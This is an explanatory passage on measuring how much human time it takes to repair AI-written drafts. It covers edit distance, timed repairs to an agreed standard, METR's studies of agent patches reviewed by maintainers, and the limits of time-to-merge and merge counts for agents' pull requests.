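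Scarton and colleagues found some support for edit counts when they compared one editor's time and HTER with the average time that the other four editors spent on the same segments. The editor's time correlated with that average at 0.58 to 0.63, and the editor's HTER at 0.45 to 0.62. HTER was therefore nearly as good as timing a single editor for predicting how long a repair would take someone else.

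Differences between people can still hide a real difference between tools or create the appearance of one. In *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023) compared the commercial system DeepL with their own custom system. They divided a news article into two halves and 18 translation students into two groups. Each group corrected DeepL's translation of one half and the custom system's translation of the other. The table gives keystrokes and seconds per token.

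| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half | DeepL: 1.37 keystrokes, 4.47 seconds | Custom: 2.91 keystrokes, 5.17 seconds |
| Second half | Custom: 1.82 keystrokes, 4.35 seconds | DeepL: 0.89 keystrokes, 5.27 seconds |

On both halves, DeepL's drafts needed about half as many keystrokes. Time depended more on the group. Group 1 took about 4.4 seconds per token and Group 2 about 5.2, whichever system's drafts they were correcting. After Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver excluded extreme values, DeepL's drafts needed 59% fewer keystrokes but took only 15% less time, so inferring the time saved from the typing saved would have produced a large overestimate.

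### Why some small edits are slow

In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012) looked for the kinds of error that make a small edit slow. Eight editors corrected machine translations from English into Spanish. For each editor, Koponen and colleagues selected four sentences that had taken a long time per word despite few edits. They compared these with sentences of similar length and edit rate that the same editor had finished faster.

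In the faster sentences, 18% of the errors were correct words in the wrong grammatical form, compared with 10% in the slower ones. Mistranslated idioms, words with the wrong part of speech and phrases in the wrong order were more common in the slower sentences. One system translated the name of the German town Bad Homburg as "mala Homburg", taking "Bad" for the English adjective. The correction is one word, but the editor first has to recognise that "Bad Homburg" is a place name. With only 32 sentences in each group, the percentages are rough.

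Koponen and colleagues also had all eight editors correct the same 20 translations. The editors varied less in how much they changed than in how long they took. One editor had the third-slowest times but the second-lowest edit rate, apparently from planning each correction before typing it. Others typed a change, deleted it and tried again.

People are not especially good at predicting the effort either. Before any editing, Moorkens and colleagues asked six translators to sort the 80 segments into those that needed complete retranslation, some editing, or little or no editing. All six agreed on only 13 segments. Four of them corrected the segments at least two weeks later, and the average predictions correlated at 0.65 with the edit rate but only 0.49 with editing time. A group of students later corrected the same segments, and the segment they edited most was one the translators had expected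 to need little or no editing. The ratings of repair effort that Dibia and colleagues collected were also predictions, so these results are a reason to be cautious about them.

### Edits to existing code

Programmers often ask an AI system to change existing code, and most of the file stays the same. Gruzinov and colleagues argue that this shared text makes different revisions look alike. Suppose the AI changes 20 lines of a 1,000-line file and the programmer then rewrites all 20. The AI's version and the final version differ in only 2% of their lines, although none of the AI's changes remain.

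Excision Score first removes the text shared by the original, the model's revision and a reference revision. It then compares what is left, checking which short runs of tokens each revision added, kept or deleted. A model that returns the file unchanged scores about zero, whereas an ordinary similarity measure would give it a high score.

Gruzinov and colleagues tested Excision Score on 26,568 attempts by nine models to fix small bugs. The score's correlation with passing the tests was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the best older measure. They then added the same long passage of random characters to the start of every version of each program. This lowered the correlation for ordinary edit similarity from about 0.51 to 0.40 but did not change the one for Excision Score. On another dataset, where the expected edits covered about 21% of the code instead of 5%, the measures did not differ significantly.

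These correlations are with test results, so they do not show that Excision Score measures fix-up effort. But the argument about shared text also applies to repairs. In the 1,000-line file, dividing the programmer's 20 changed lines by the AI's 20 gives 100%, which describes what happened to the draft much better than the 2% from dividing by the whole file.

Edit distance can also indicate how much unnecessary change a reviewer has to read. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked and put one or two small bugs in each, so the smallest repair was known in advance. They then asked models to fix the bugs and calculated how much more the models had changed than necessary:

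> excess edit distance = d(buggy code, model's repair) − d(buggy code, smallest repair)

Here *d* is Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version. Zhu and colleagues chose tokens so that long variable names would not inflate the result. Suppose a function has 100 tokens. If the smallest repair replaces 1 token and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. The leading models they tested had an average excess of 0.195. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60 to fix a bug that required changing a single line. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points.

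Zhu and colleagues tested whether the number matches developers' judgments by showing three developers 100 blinded pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests. When the developers reached a decision, they found the patch with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original code in 96.9%.

These are judgements about which patch is easier, without any timing. The agreement is probably so high because the two patches in each pair had the same purpose, both worked, and the functions averaged only about ten lines. A large edit is not always wasteful. Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 patches with high excess, and about 18% of those they could classify were valid alternative fixes. For most real tasks, nobody knows the smallest repair in advance, so a team would have to use its own final version instead.

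### A sign error and a rename

Suppose an AI system writes two analysis programs for a researcher. The first has a plus sign where there should be a minus, but it runs and produces plausible numbers. The researcher spends two hours finding the error, then fixes it by changing one character. The second is correct but uses the name `lr` where the project's convention is `learning_rate`. The researcher fixes this in a minute with the editor's rename command, which changes 200 lines.

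| | Sign error | Rename |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 2,200 |
| Tokens | 1 | 200 |
| Lines | 1 | 200 |
| Minutes | 120 | 1 |

If each program would have taken 90 minutes to write by hand, and prompting and an initial reading took 15 minutes, the draft with the sign error lost the researcher 45 minutes and the draft with the wrong name saved 74. Edit distance ranks the two drafts in the wrong order, whatever unit it uses. Counting identical replacements once would reduce the rename to a single edit, but the two repairs would then only look equal. The sign error took long to fix because nothing in the program showed where it was, and it would have taken even longer if the researcher had needed to rerun an experiment.

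### When edit distance is usable

Edit distance is a reasonable substitute for repair time when the drafts are for similar tasks, their defects are easy to see, and someone has timed enough repairs to know how long an edit takes.

Edit size is a good measure of effort for weekly reports written to the same template, since changing a sentence takes about as long in one report as in another. Pooling these reports with bug fixes would mix edits that take seconds with edits that take hours. When two tools are compared, the same people should correct drafts from both, because one group of editors may be faster than another.

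A defect is visible if an ordinary reading reveals it, as with a misspelt name or a missing section, or if an error message points to it. If a defect is hidden, a small edit distance or a high retained fraction may only mean that the editor missed it.

Timing a sample of repairs turns the count into minutes. A team might time 30 repairs and fit a straight line:

> reading and repair time = a + b × number of edits

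The constant *a* is the time it takes to read a draft that needs no changes, and *b* is the extra time per edit. If *a* is 8 minutes and *b* is 0.4 minutes per changed word, a draft with 50 changed words takes about 28 minutes. Without the constant, the estimated time for an unedited draft would be zero. In the study by Ahsan and colleagues, translators took about 37 seconds before their first action on a machine-translated sentence, almost the same as when translating from scratch.

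The team can then time a few more repairs to see how far off the predictions are. It also has to recalibrate when the tool changes, because *b* depends on the mix of errors. If a new model makes far fewer spelling mistakes but just as many sign errors, the number of edits will fall much faster than repair time.

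## Timing the repair to an agreed standard

Timing a repair gives the effort in minutes, so a team doesn't have to assume how long an edit takes. But someone has to do each repair under observation, and the result depends on when the timer runs and who decides the work is finished.

### Running the clock

A team should write down what counts as finished before anyone sees a draft, because people who have spent an hour on a repair are inclined to call it done. For a change to a program, the standard might be that the project's tests pass, any new behaviour has its own tests and documentation, the code follows the project's style, and a maintainer would merge it without asking for changes.

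The standard should require more than a maintainer's approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes for slow software. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant speed-up or made the program slower, and nearly half changed how the program behaves on inputs that the fix's own tests don't cover. If a draft is meant to achieve something measurable, such as a speed-up, the standard should also require someone to measure the result.

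The person repairing the draft should be someone who would normally do this kind of work, because familiarity with a project affects both repair time and baseline time. METR expects contractors new to a code base to take longer than its regular contributors would. Subtracting a regular contributor's repair time from a newcomer's baseline would therefore exaggerate the saving. Repair also takes longer for someone who didn't write the prompt, because they first have to work out what the draft is for.

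Timing starts when the repairer opens the draft. Starting at the first edit would leave out the initial reading, which can be most of the work. For the sign error in the previous section, the repairer spent almost all of the two hours before making the only edit.

The clock pauses whenever the repairer turns to something else, but it keeps running while they wait idly for a test or for the model. If a programmer opens a draft at 10:00 and finishes at 11:10, with a 25-minute phone call in between, the elapsed time is 70 minutes and the active time is 45.

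It's best to log breaks as they happen. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers, who worked remotely. The system timed each person from gaining access to the code to submitting a solution. Many took breaks, and for most of those who did, Borg and colleagues had to replace the recorded time with the participant's own estimate.

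Finally, a grader who does not know where the draft came from decides whether the result meets the standard. The repairer wants to be finished and may accept the work too early, and a grader who knows that a model wrote the code may be harsher or more lenient. Mixing in work that people did without AI helps hide the source and shows how often the grader rejects good work. If the grader sends something back, the extra minutes spent fixing it count as repair time.

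Some faults get past the grader too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 4,505 pull requests that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Within 30 days, 4.5% of them had a verified follow-up fix. Over a shared observation period, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. A repair clock misses the minutes spent on these later fixes, so a team should go back to its records after a month and add them.

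### Estimating repairs without a clock

In August 2025, METR applied a strict standard for finished work to AI-written code, although it estimated the repair times instead of measuring them. It took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from a JavaScript library called stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%).

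METR picked one attempt per task at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. The reviewers checked each patch (the set of changes the agent proposed) for five kinds of problem, any of which would stop a maintainer from merging it. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge. Each had at least three of the five kinds of problem, and three had all five.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
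|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column.

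METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four patches that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. An individual patch that failed could still need less repair time than one that passed.

One of the Hypothesis patches dealt with type aliases, which are alternative names for kinds of data. Hypothesis generates example data for tests, and users can register their own rules for doing so. The agent's code ignored any rule users had registered for an alias, so it failed two tests. METR put the repair at 20 minutes. A patch for stdlib added a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The function worked correctly, but the patch lacked adequate tests, documentation and formatting. METR put that repair at 30 minutes, 10 minutes longer than the repair to the Hypothesis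 patch, whose core function was faulty.

METR calls these estimates very rough. They may be too high, because the people who made them had not written the original code, and the original developers know their projects better and might have been faster. They may also be too low, because the estimators compared each patch with a human developer's version, which makes faults easier to find. The average of 26 minutes is especially uncertain because it comes from only four repairs. If one had taken 20 minutes longer, the average would have been 31.

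Subtracting these figures from the original 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, gives a saving of 52 minutes for a patch that passed and 36 for the average patch, but both savings are uncertain. The 78 minutes is an average over many tasks, and the four passing patches may have been for short ones. It also comes from METR's earlier trial of AI assistance, in which developers could use AI on some tasks, so it may not be a purely unaided time. The repair estimates leave out prompting, and METR does not separate reading from fixing. If the four tasks had taken 45 minutes each without AI, and prompting and reading had added 15 minutes to the repair, the saving would have been 4 minutes (45 − 15 − 26) instead of 52. A proper baseline requires an experiment in which people do comparable tasks without AI.

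### Reviewers who reject finished work

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers judged the patches. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches from five models. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests models on real software problems. METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged, and did not reveal the source of any patch.

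The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a sign of noise in the reviews, since all of those patches had already been judged good enough once. Some of the disagreement may have other causes. The problems were old, and the projects' standards may have changed since. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. Blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a human patch or recognise a model's style.

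A reviewer like this also distorts repair times. If finished work has a 68% chance of approval per submission, it needs an average of about 1.5 submissions (1/0.68). If each rejection adds 10 minutes of work, the reviewer adds about 5 minutes to the average measured repair time, regardless of the draft's quality.

METR corrected for noise by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate for a model by their acceptance rate for human patches:

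> adjusted acceptance = acceptance of AI patches / acceptance of human patches

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50% (34/68). METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, after a small check had found few valid patches among them. The automated scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for noise.

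Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Let *a* be the chance that they accept a patch that meets the standard, *b* the chance that they accept one that does not, and *t* the true share that meets it. Then

> observed acceptance = a · t + b · (1 − t), so t = (observed acceptance − b) / (a − b)

If *a* is 68%, *b* is zero and the observed rate is 34%, then *t* is 50%, as in METR's method. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, *t* falls to 41%. A team can estimate *b* by planting patches with known faults among those under review.

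The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate for the same model between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this source of uncertainty.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, which distinguishes nearly finished patches from useless ones among those they rejected. Human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. Since maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches but rated only about 15% below 80%, at least half of the rejected ones must have been close to acceptable, so much of the noise in the accept-or-reject decisions is about final details.

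Even when METR counted every AI patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were only about half of their automated scores, so fussiness over details does not explain the gap.

Two patches with the same progress rating can take very different times to repair. The last 10% could be a rename that takes a minute or a sign error that takes two hours. To convert the rating into minutes, a team would have to assume that it equals the share of the working time already done. A patch rated 80% on a 60-minute task would then need 12 more minutes. The team could test this assumption by timing a few of the repairs.

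METR also asked the maintainers for their review times and baseline times, but its write-up reports neither. With those figures, one could at least calculate the time saved on patches that maintainers accepted unchanged, not counting time spent on prompting and later correction. For rejected patches, one would also need the repair time, which METR did not ask for.

Both studies also describe old models. The newest models in the March study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model in the August study, succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. Capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The 26-minute repair and the 24-point gap are therefore best read as examples of the method.

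The agents in both studies had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR points out that better prompting or feedback might fix many of the problems. Telling an agent that it forgot the documentation takes seconds, but someone still has to read what it then writes. A timed study should therefore let repairers send work back to the agent, and count the time they spend writing the request, waiting idly and checking the answer.

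### The time spent checking

Time spent checking is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace. A programmer may study a suggestion for twenty seconds before accepting it, but the log records only the acceptance. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured this time in *Reading Between the Lines* by having programmers label recordings of their own work.

Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers at a large organisation each work on a coding task with GitHub Copilot for up to about 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a video of their screen, split into segments wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or they accepted or rejected one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as verifying a suggestion, writing new code or looking up documentation. The researchers call this list of activities CUPS, short for CodeRec User Programming States. The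 programmers applied 3,137 labels in total.

Five of the activities exist only because of the assistant, and they correspond roughly to the human costs in the net-saving equation.

| Term of the equation | Activities in CUPS | Average share of session |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writing prompts (11.6%), waiting for a suggestion (4.2%) | 15.8% |
| Reading | Verifying a suggestion (22.4%), putting off verification (1.4%) | 23.8% |
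| Repair | Editing the last suggestion | 11.9% |

Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code came second at about 14%. Verifying and editing together took 34.3%, so timing only the edits would have captured about a third of that time. The share varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

The actual time spent checking was probably higher. Programmers could give each segment only one label, and if they checked a suggestion and then typed, they had to label the segment as typing. Running and debugging code, which had its own label, took another 11% of the session, and some of that time presumably went to testing Copilot's suggestions.

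Checking also continues after acceptance, so timing should not stop there. Mozannar and colleagues looked at suggestions that programmers had accepted with the intention of checking them later. Verification took an average of 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, but 15.21 seconds with the later checking included. Even for suggestions that programmers had checked before accepting, the average rose from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions whose checking they had put off, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

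The study had no group without Copilot, so it doesn't show that Copilot wasted the programmers' time. The half of the session they spent prompting, reading and repairing may have replaced an even longer stretch of writing. The percentages also describe Copilot as of August 2022, when it offered short suggestions during small tasks. Someone using a current agent may read one long change instead of dozens of short ones, and could spend a larger or smaller share of their time checking.

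The labelling method is easier to reuse for timing repairs than the percentages are. Four labels would be enough: prompting, reading, repairing and anything else. Labelling is slow, though. Sessions averaged 12 minutes of coding but took about an hour in all, including the instructions, the labelling and a questionnaire. A team could label a small sample and time the rest with an ordinary clock.

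### Drafts that nobody repairs

In everyday work, people choose which drafts to repair. If a draft seems hopeless, they write their own version, and no repair time is recorded. The recorded repairs therefore come mostly from better drafts, so their average time understates how long drafts in general take to repair.

In a simple example, 60 out of 100 drafts need 10 minutes of repair and 40 need an hour. Writing from scratch takes 40 minutes and reading a draft takes 5. For simplicity, prompting takes no time, no draft needs correcting later, and the reader can tell good drafts from bad ones. People will repair the 60 good drafts and replace the 40 bad ones. The average recorded repair is then 10 minutes, but it would have been 30 if someone had repaired every draft.

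The saving depends on what happens to the bad drafts and whether anyone counts them.

| How the team measures | What happens to the 40 bad drafts | Average saving per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, counting only repaired drafts | Nobody counts them | 25 minutes |
| Free choice, counting every draft | People read them and start over | 13 minutes |
| Assigned repairs with a 15-minute limit | People try to repair them for 15 minutes, then start over | 7 minutes |
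| Assigned repairs with no limit | People spend an hour repairing each one | 5 minutes |

The 25-minute figure is wrong as an estimate for all 100 drafts because it omits the time people spent reading the bad ones. The other three figures are correct, but they measure different things. If a team wants to know what a tool is worth in ordinary use, it should let people choose which drafts to fix and count every draft, which gives 13 minutes. This figure rightly includes the effect of users' skill at spotting bad drafts, since they will also use it at work.

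Repair times are a poor way to compare two tools when people can choose which drafts to abandon. Suppose one tool produces 40 bad drafts per hundred and another produces 20, and good drafts from either take 10 minutes to repair. If people abandon all the bad drafts, the recorded repairs will average 10 minutes for both tools, although the second is clearly better. People may also give up sooner on drafts from a tool they distrust, which would remove its slower repairs from the record and lower its average repair time.

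The team avoids this problem by drawing drafts at random from everything the tools produced, including those that look hopeless, and assigning them randomly to repairers. Borg and colleagues used a similar design to test whether code written with AI help is harder for other people to extend. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a program, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. The time they took did not differ significantly between programs written with AI and those written without it.

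Their participants were extending working programs, not repairing faulty drafts, and the assistants dated from late 2024. Borg and colleagues also passed on only valid solutions from the first phase. Random assignment prevents later selection, but it cannot restore drafts that were already filtered out. In the main analysis of its March study, METR likewise sent maintainers only the AI patches that had passed the tests. To measure the repair time of an average draft, a team has to draw its sample before any such check.

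Forcing people to finish every repair is wasteful and unlike real work. A time limit is a reasonable compromise. The repairer must try for, say, 15 minutes and may then start over. Starting over should be optional, because someone two minutes from finishing ought to carry on. If they do start over, the clock keeps running, and the time they spend on the new version may differ from the baseline because they have learned something from the failed draft.

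The limit leaves some repair times unknown. For the 40 bad drafts in the example, the record shows only that the repair would have taken more than 15 minutes. Dropping them would bring back the original bias, and entering them as 15-minute repairs would make the average look better than it is. The team can instead report that 60% of drafts met the standard within 15 minutes, or give the median repair time, which is 10 minutes here and does not depend on how long the unfinished repairs would have taken. It can also report the average time spent on repair up to the limit:

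> (60 × 10 + 40 × 15) / 100 = 12 minutes

This number is useful for comparing two tools if the limit is the same for both. A longer limit reveals more of the difficult repairs but takes more of the repairers' time.

A fixed budget of time is another way to avoid discarding unfinished work. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The standard was the program's running time after the Opus 4.6 group's work. A computer can measure this, so the comparison did not depend on a reviewer's opinion. The speed-up is relative to the older model, so it does not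 show how much time AI saves over working without it.

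## Reading time to merge

Time to merge is easy to measure because GitHub already records when each pull request was opened and merged. But often most of that time is spent waiting.

### What happens between opening and merging

A request queues whenever nobody is working on it, because either a reviewer hasn't started or the author hasn't replied. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. Reviewing is the time a maintainer spends reading the change and commenting on it. Revising is the time the author spends responding, perhaps by having an agent fix something.

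Suppose request A corrects a formula in a project's documentation and request B adds support for a new file format. Request A's reviewer is away until Thursday, while request B's reviewer is available immediately.

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | 71 h 15 min | 3 h |
| Automated checks | 30 min | 1 h |
| Reviewing | 10 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Revising | 5 min | 2 h 30 min |
| **Time to merge** | **72 h** | **8 h** |
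| **Human work** | **15 min** | **4 h** |

Request A takes nine times as long to merge but needs a sixteenth of the work.

Time to merge can also increase because a project becomes stricter, even if the drafts are no worse. *GitHub Actions* (2022) examines projects that adopted GitHub's tool for automating checks and similar routine tasks. After adopting it, the projects accepted fewer pull requests on average, and the accepted ones drew more discussion and took longer to merge.

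Time to merge leaves out work done before the request opens. If a programmer spends two hours repairing an agent's code, then opens a request and merges it immediately, the time to merge is about a minute.

### Requests that never merge

Like the average repair time, the average time to merge leaves out the worst drafts, in this case because maintainers close them without merging. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), for example, sorts 8,106 agent-written fixes into merged, closed and open, but calculates times only for the merged ones.

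Suppose a team looks at ten requests. Maintainers merged six, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 days, and closed two without merging them, after 4 and 20 days. Two are still open, after 6 and 7 days. The merged requests took an average of 4 days. If maintainers had rejected the 12-day request instead of merging it, the average would have fallen to 2.4 days, even though the team would have had one fewer usable change.

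The team should therefore report the merged share beside the time. That share is 60% if the open requests count as failures and 75% (6 of 8) if the team leaves them out. Statisticians call the open requests censored, because the team knows only that each has lasted at least six or seven days. Censoring can affect most of a dataset. In *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022), which studies how long projects last, about 62% of the projects were censored.

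A Kaplan–Meier survival curve uses this partial information. It estimates the share of requests still undecided after *t* days:

> S(t) = product, over each day up to t with a decision, of (1 − decisions that day / requests undecided and still under observation just before)

By day 5, six of the ten requests have a decision, so S is 40%. The two open requests leave the record at 6 and 7 days, so two remain under observation. One of those merges on day 12, which halves S to 20%. In effect, the method shifts the weight of the open requests to the ones that lasted longer, so the last two decisions count for 20% each instead of 10%.

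| Days since opening | Merged | Closed without merging | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 12 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The team estimates that half of its requests merge within 5 days and about 70% merge eventually, but these figures are imprecise because they come from only ten requests. The median for the merged requests alone, 2.5 days, is too optimistic.

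Requests closed without merging should not count as censored, since that would imply they might still merge. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core project, counts both merging and closing as decisions and treats only open requests as censored. Requests that their authors had marked as not ready for review stayed open much longer. The curve is valid only if an open request has the same prospects as others that have lasted as long, so requests marked as unready should have their own curve.

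In a large project, leaving out requests that closed without merging can greatly change the average time to a decision. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 49,770 pull requests to Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. About 86% merged, 11% closed without merging and 3% were still open. The mean was 9.5 days for merged requests but 20.9 days for all requests with a decision, which implies that those closed without merging averaged about 111 days. The median merged request took only 0.3 days, so a few very slow requests account for most of the 9.5-day mean.

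A simpler remedy is to wait until pull requests have had time to merge. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity, does this by leaving roughly the last ten days out of its count. It found that 72.7% of 858,450 requests from Cursor's agent between late August and mid-October 2026 had merged.

### How agents' requests compare with people's

Many studies of pull requests by AI agents use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 requests from GitHub. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) describes its most popular subset, which contains 33,596 agent-written requests to 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark).

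Merge rates differ widely even between studies that start from AIDev. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that 77% of 9,428 closed agent pull requests to Python projects had been merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which includes only projects with at least 500 stars, found that 61% of 11,048 had been merged.

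The choice of agents matters as much as the choice of projects. In the Python sample, merge rates ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex, which wrote almost two-thirds of the requests. Without Codex, the overall rate would have been 55%. This doesn't show that Codex wrote better code, because people may have given it easier tasks. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) note in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that agents' merge rates have tended to be lower than people's. In their own analysis of 40,214 AIDev requests, the submitter's characteristics influenced whether a request merged more than any other factor did, for both agents and people.

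Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared time to merge for 2,275 merged agent requests and 2,275 merged human requests from the same projects and periods, up to November 2025. The agents' requests merged slightly faster. In a randomly chosen pair of one agent request and one human request, the agent's would merge faster about 57% of the time. The agents' requests also drew more comments, 2.24 on average against 1.54, although the median was 1 for both.

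*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in speed, and that agents' requests received less discussion, not more. They collected over 2.5 million requests from 2,860 repositories that had received both kinds.

| | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, May 2025 | About 20 minutes | About 5 hours |
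| Median time to merge, early 2026 | 2–3 hours | About 8 hours |
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| Reviewed only by the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Reviewed by someone else | 25.4% | 48.0% |

The disagreement about comments may be due to the samples, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues included only merged requests to fairly popular Python projects. The definition of a comment also matters. Someone who writes "now add a test" under an agent's request is instructing the agent as much as reviewing its work, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) puts such instructions in a separate category.

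A request can merge quickly because the draft was good or because nobody else read it. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for people's requests, while the median time to merge agents' requests rose from minutes to hours. More careful reviewing would explain both changes, though the projects may also have given agents harder tasks. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the person who ran the agent could count as the author checking their own work or as an independent reviewer of the agent's. That choice determines whether agents' requests appear to get more or less independent review than people's.

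Time to merge can also miss rounds of revision. Few of these studies count rounds directly, but the numbers of commits and comments give a rough estimate. In the matched sample, Devin's pull requests had clearly more of both than people's did, yet merged about as fast. If the extra commits were repairs, time to merge did not reflect them.

### What a count of merges can show

Some studies count merged pull requests instead of timing them. The best-known result comes from a 2025 working paper by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than those that did not. The study compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight that did not. The share of merges that developers soon reverted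 did not rise significantly.

Sarkar used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. This removes fixed differences between the groups, but not the effect of events such as a hiring spree at the companies that adopted the agent. Sneider (2026) points out in *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies* that the data came from Cursor's own platform and covered only 15 weeks. The comparison group had eight organisations, so one unusual company could noticeably affect the result.

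If working hours and the content of each request stayed the same, 39% more merges would mean 28% less time per request (1 − 1/1.39), or 17 minutes saved on a 60-minute task. But a count of merges does not show whether either stayed the same. Developers who split each change into two requests would double their count without doing more work, and longer hours would also raise it.

A flat merge count is just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, a US export-control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of requests that merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available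 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This evidence doesn't fully support the title. Before Fable 5 came out, 92.7% of requests from its future users already merged within a week, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merging therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied. The users might have finished the same requests in half the hours without raising the merge rate.

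Hua also found that developers who switched to newly released models merged 2.4% more requests per week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). This is better evidence about output, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. The comparison also doesn't show whether the developers worked fewer hours.

### When the work moves to the reviewer

A programmer who writes a change by hand checks much of it along the way. With an agent, the programmer can open a request without having read the code, leaving the reviewer to check it. Suppose the author used to spend 80 minutes on a change and the reviewer 15. With an agent, the author spends 5 minutes and the reviewer 50. The author saves 75 minutes, but the team saves only 40 because the reviewer spends 35 more. If the review took 100 minutes, the team would lose 10 minutes, even though the author would still save 75.

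Faster drafting can also lengthen the queue when each review takes no longer than before. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and with requests arriving at random and taking a random time to review,

> average time from opening to the end of review = 1 / (reviews possible per day − requests opened per day)

A reviewer who can handle 10 requests a day and receives 8 keeps each one for half a day on average. At 9 requests a day the average is one day, and at 9.5 it is two. A 19% increase in requests therefore quadruples the delay, although the human effort per request hasn't changed. Above 10 a day, the queue grows without limit.

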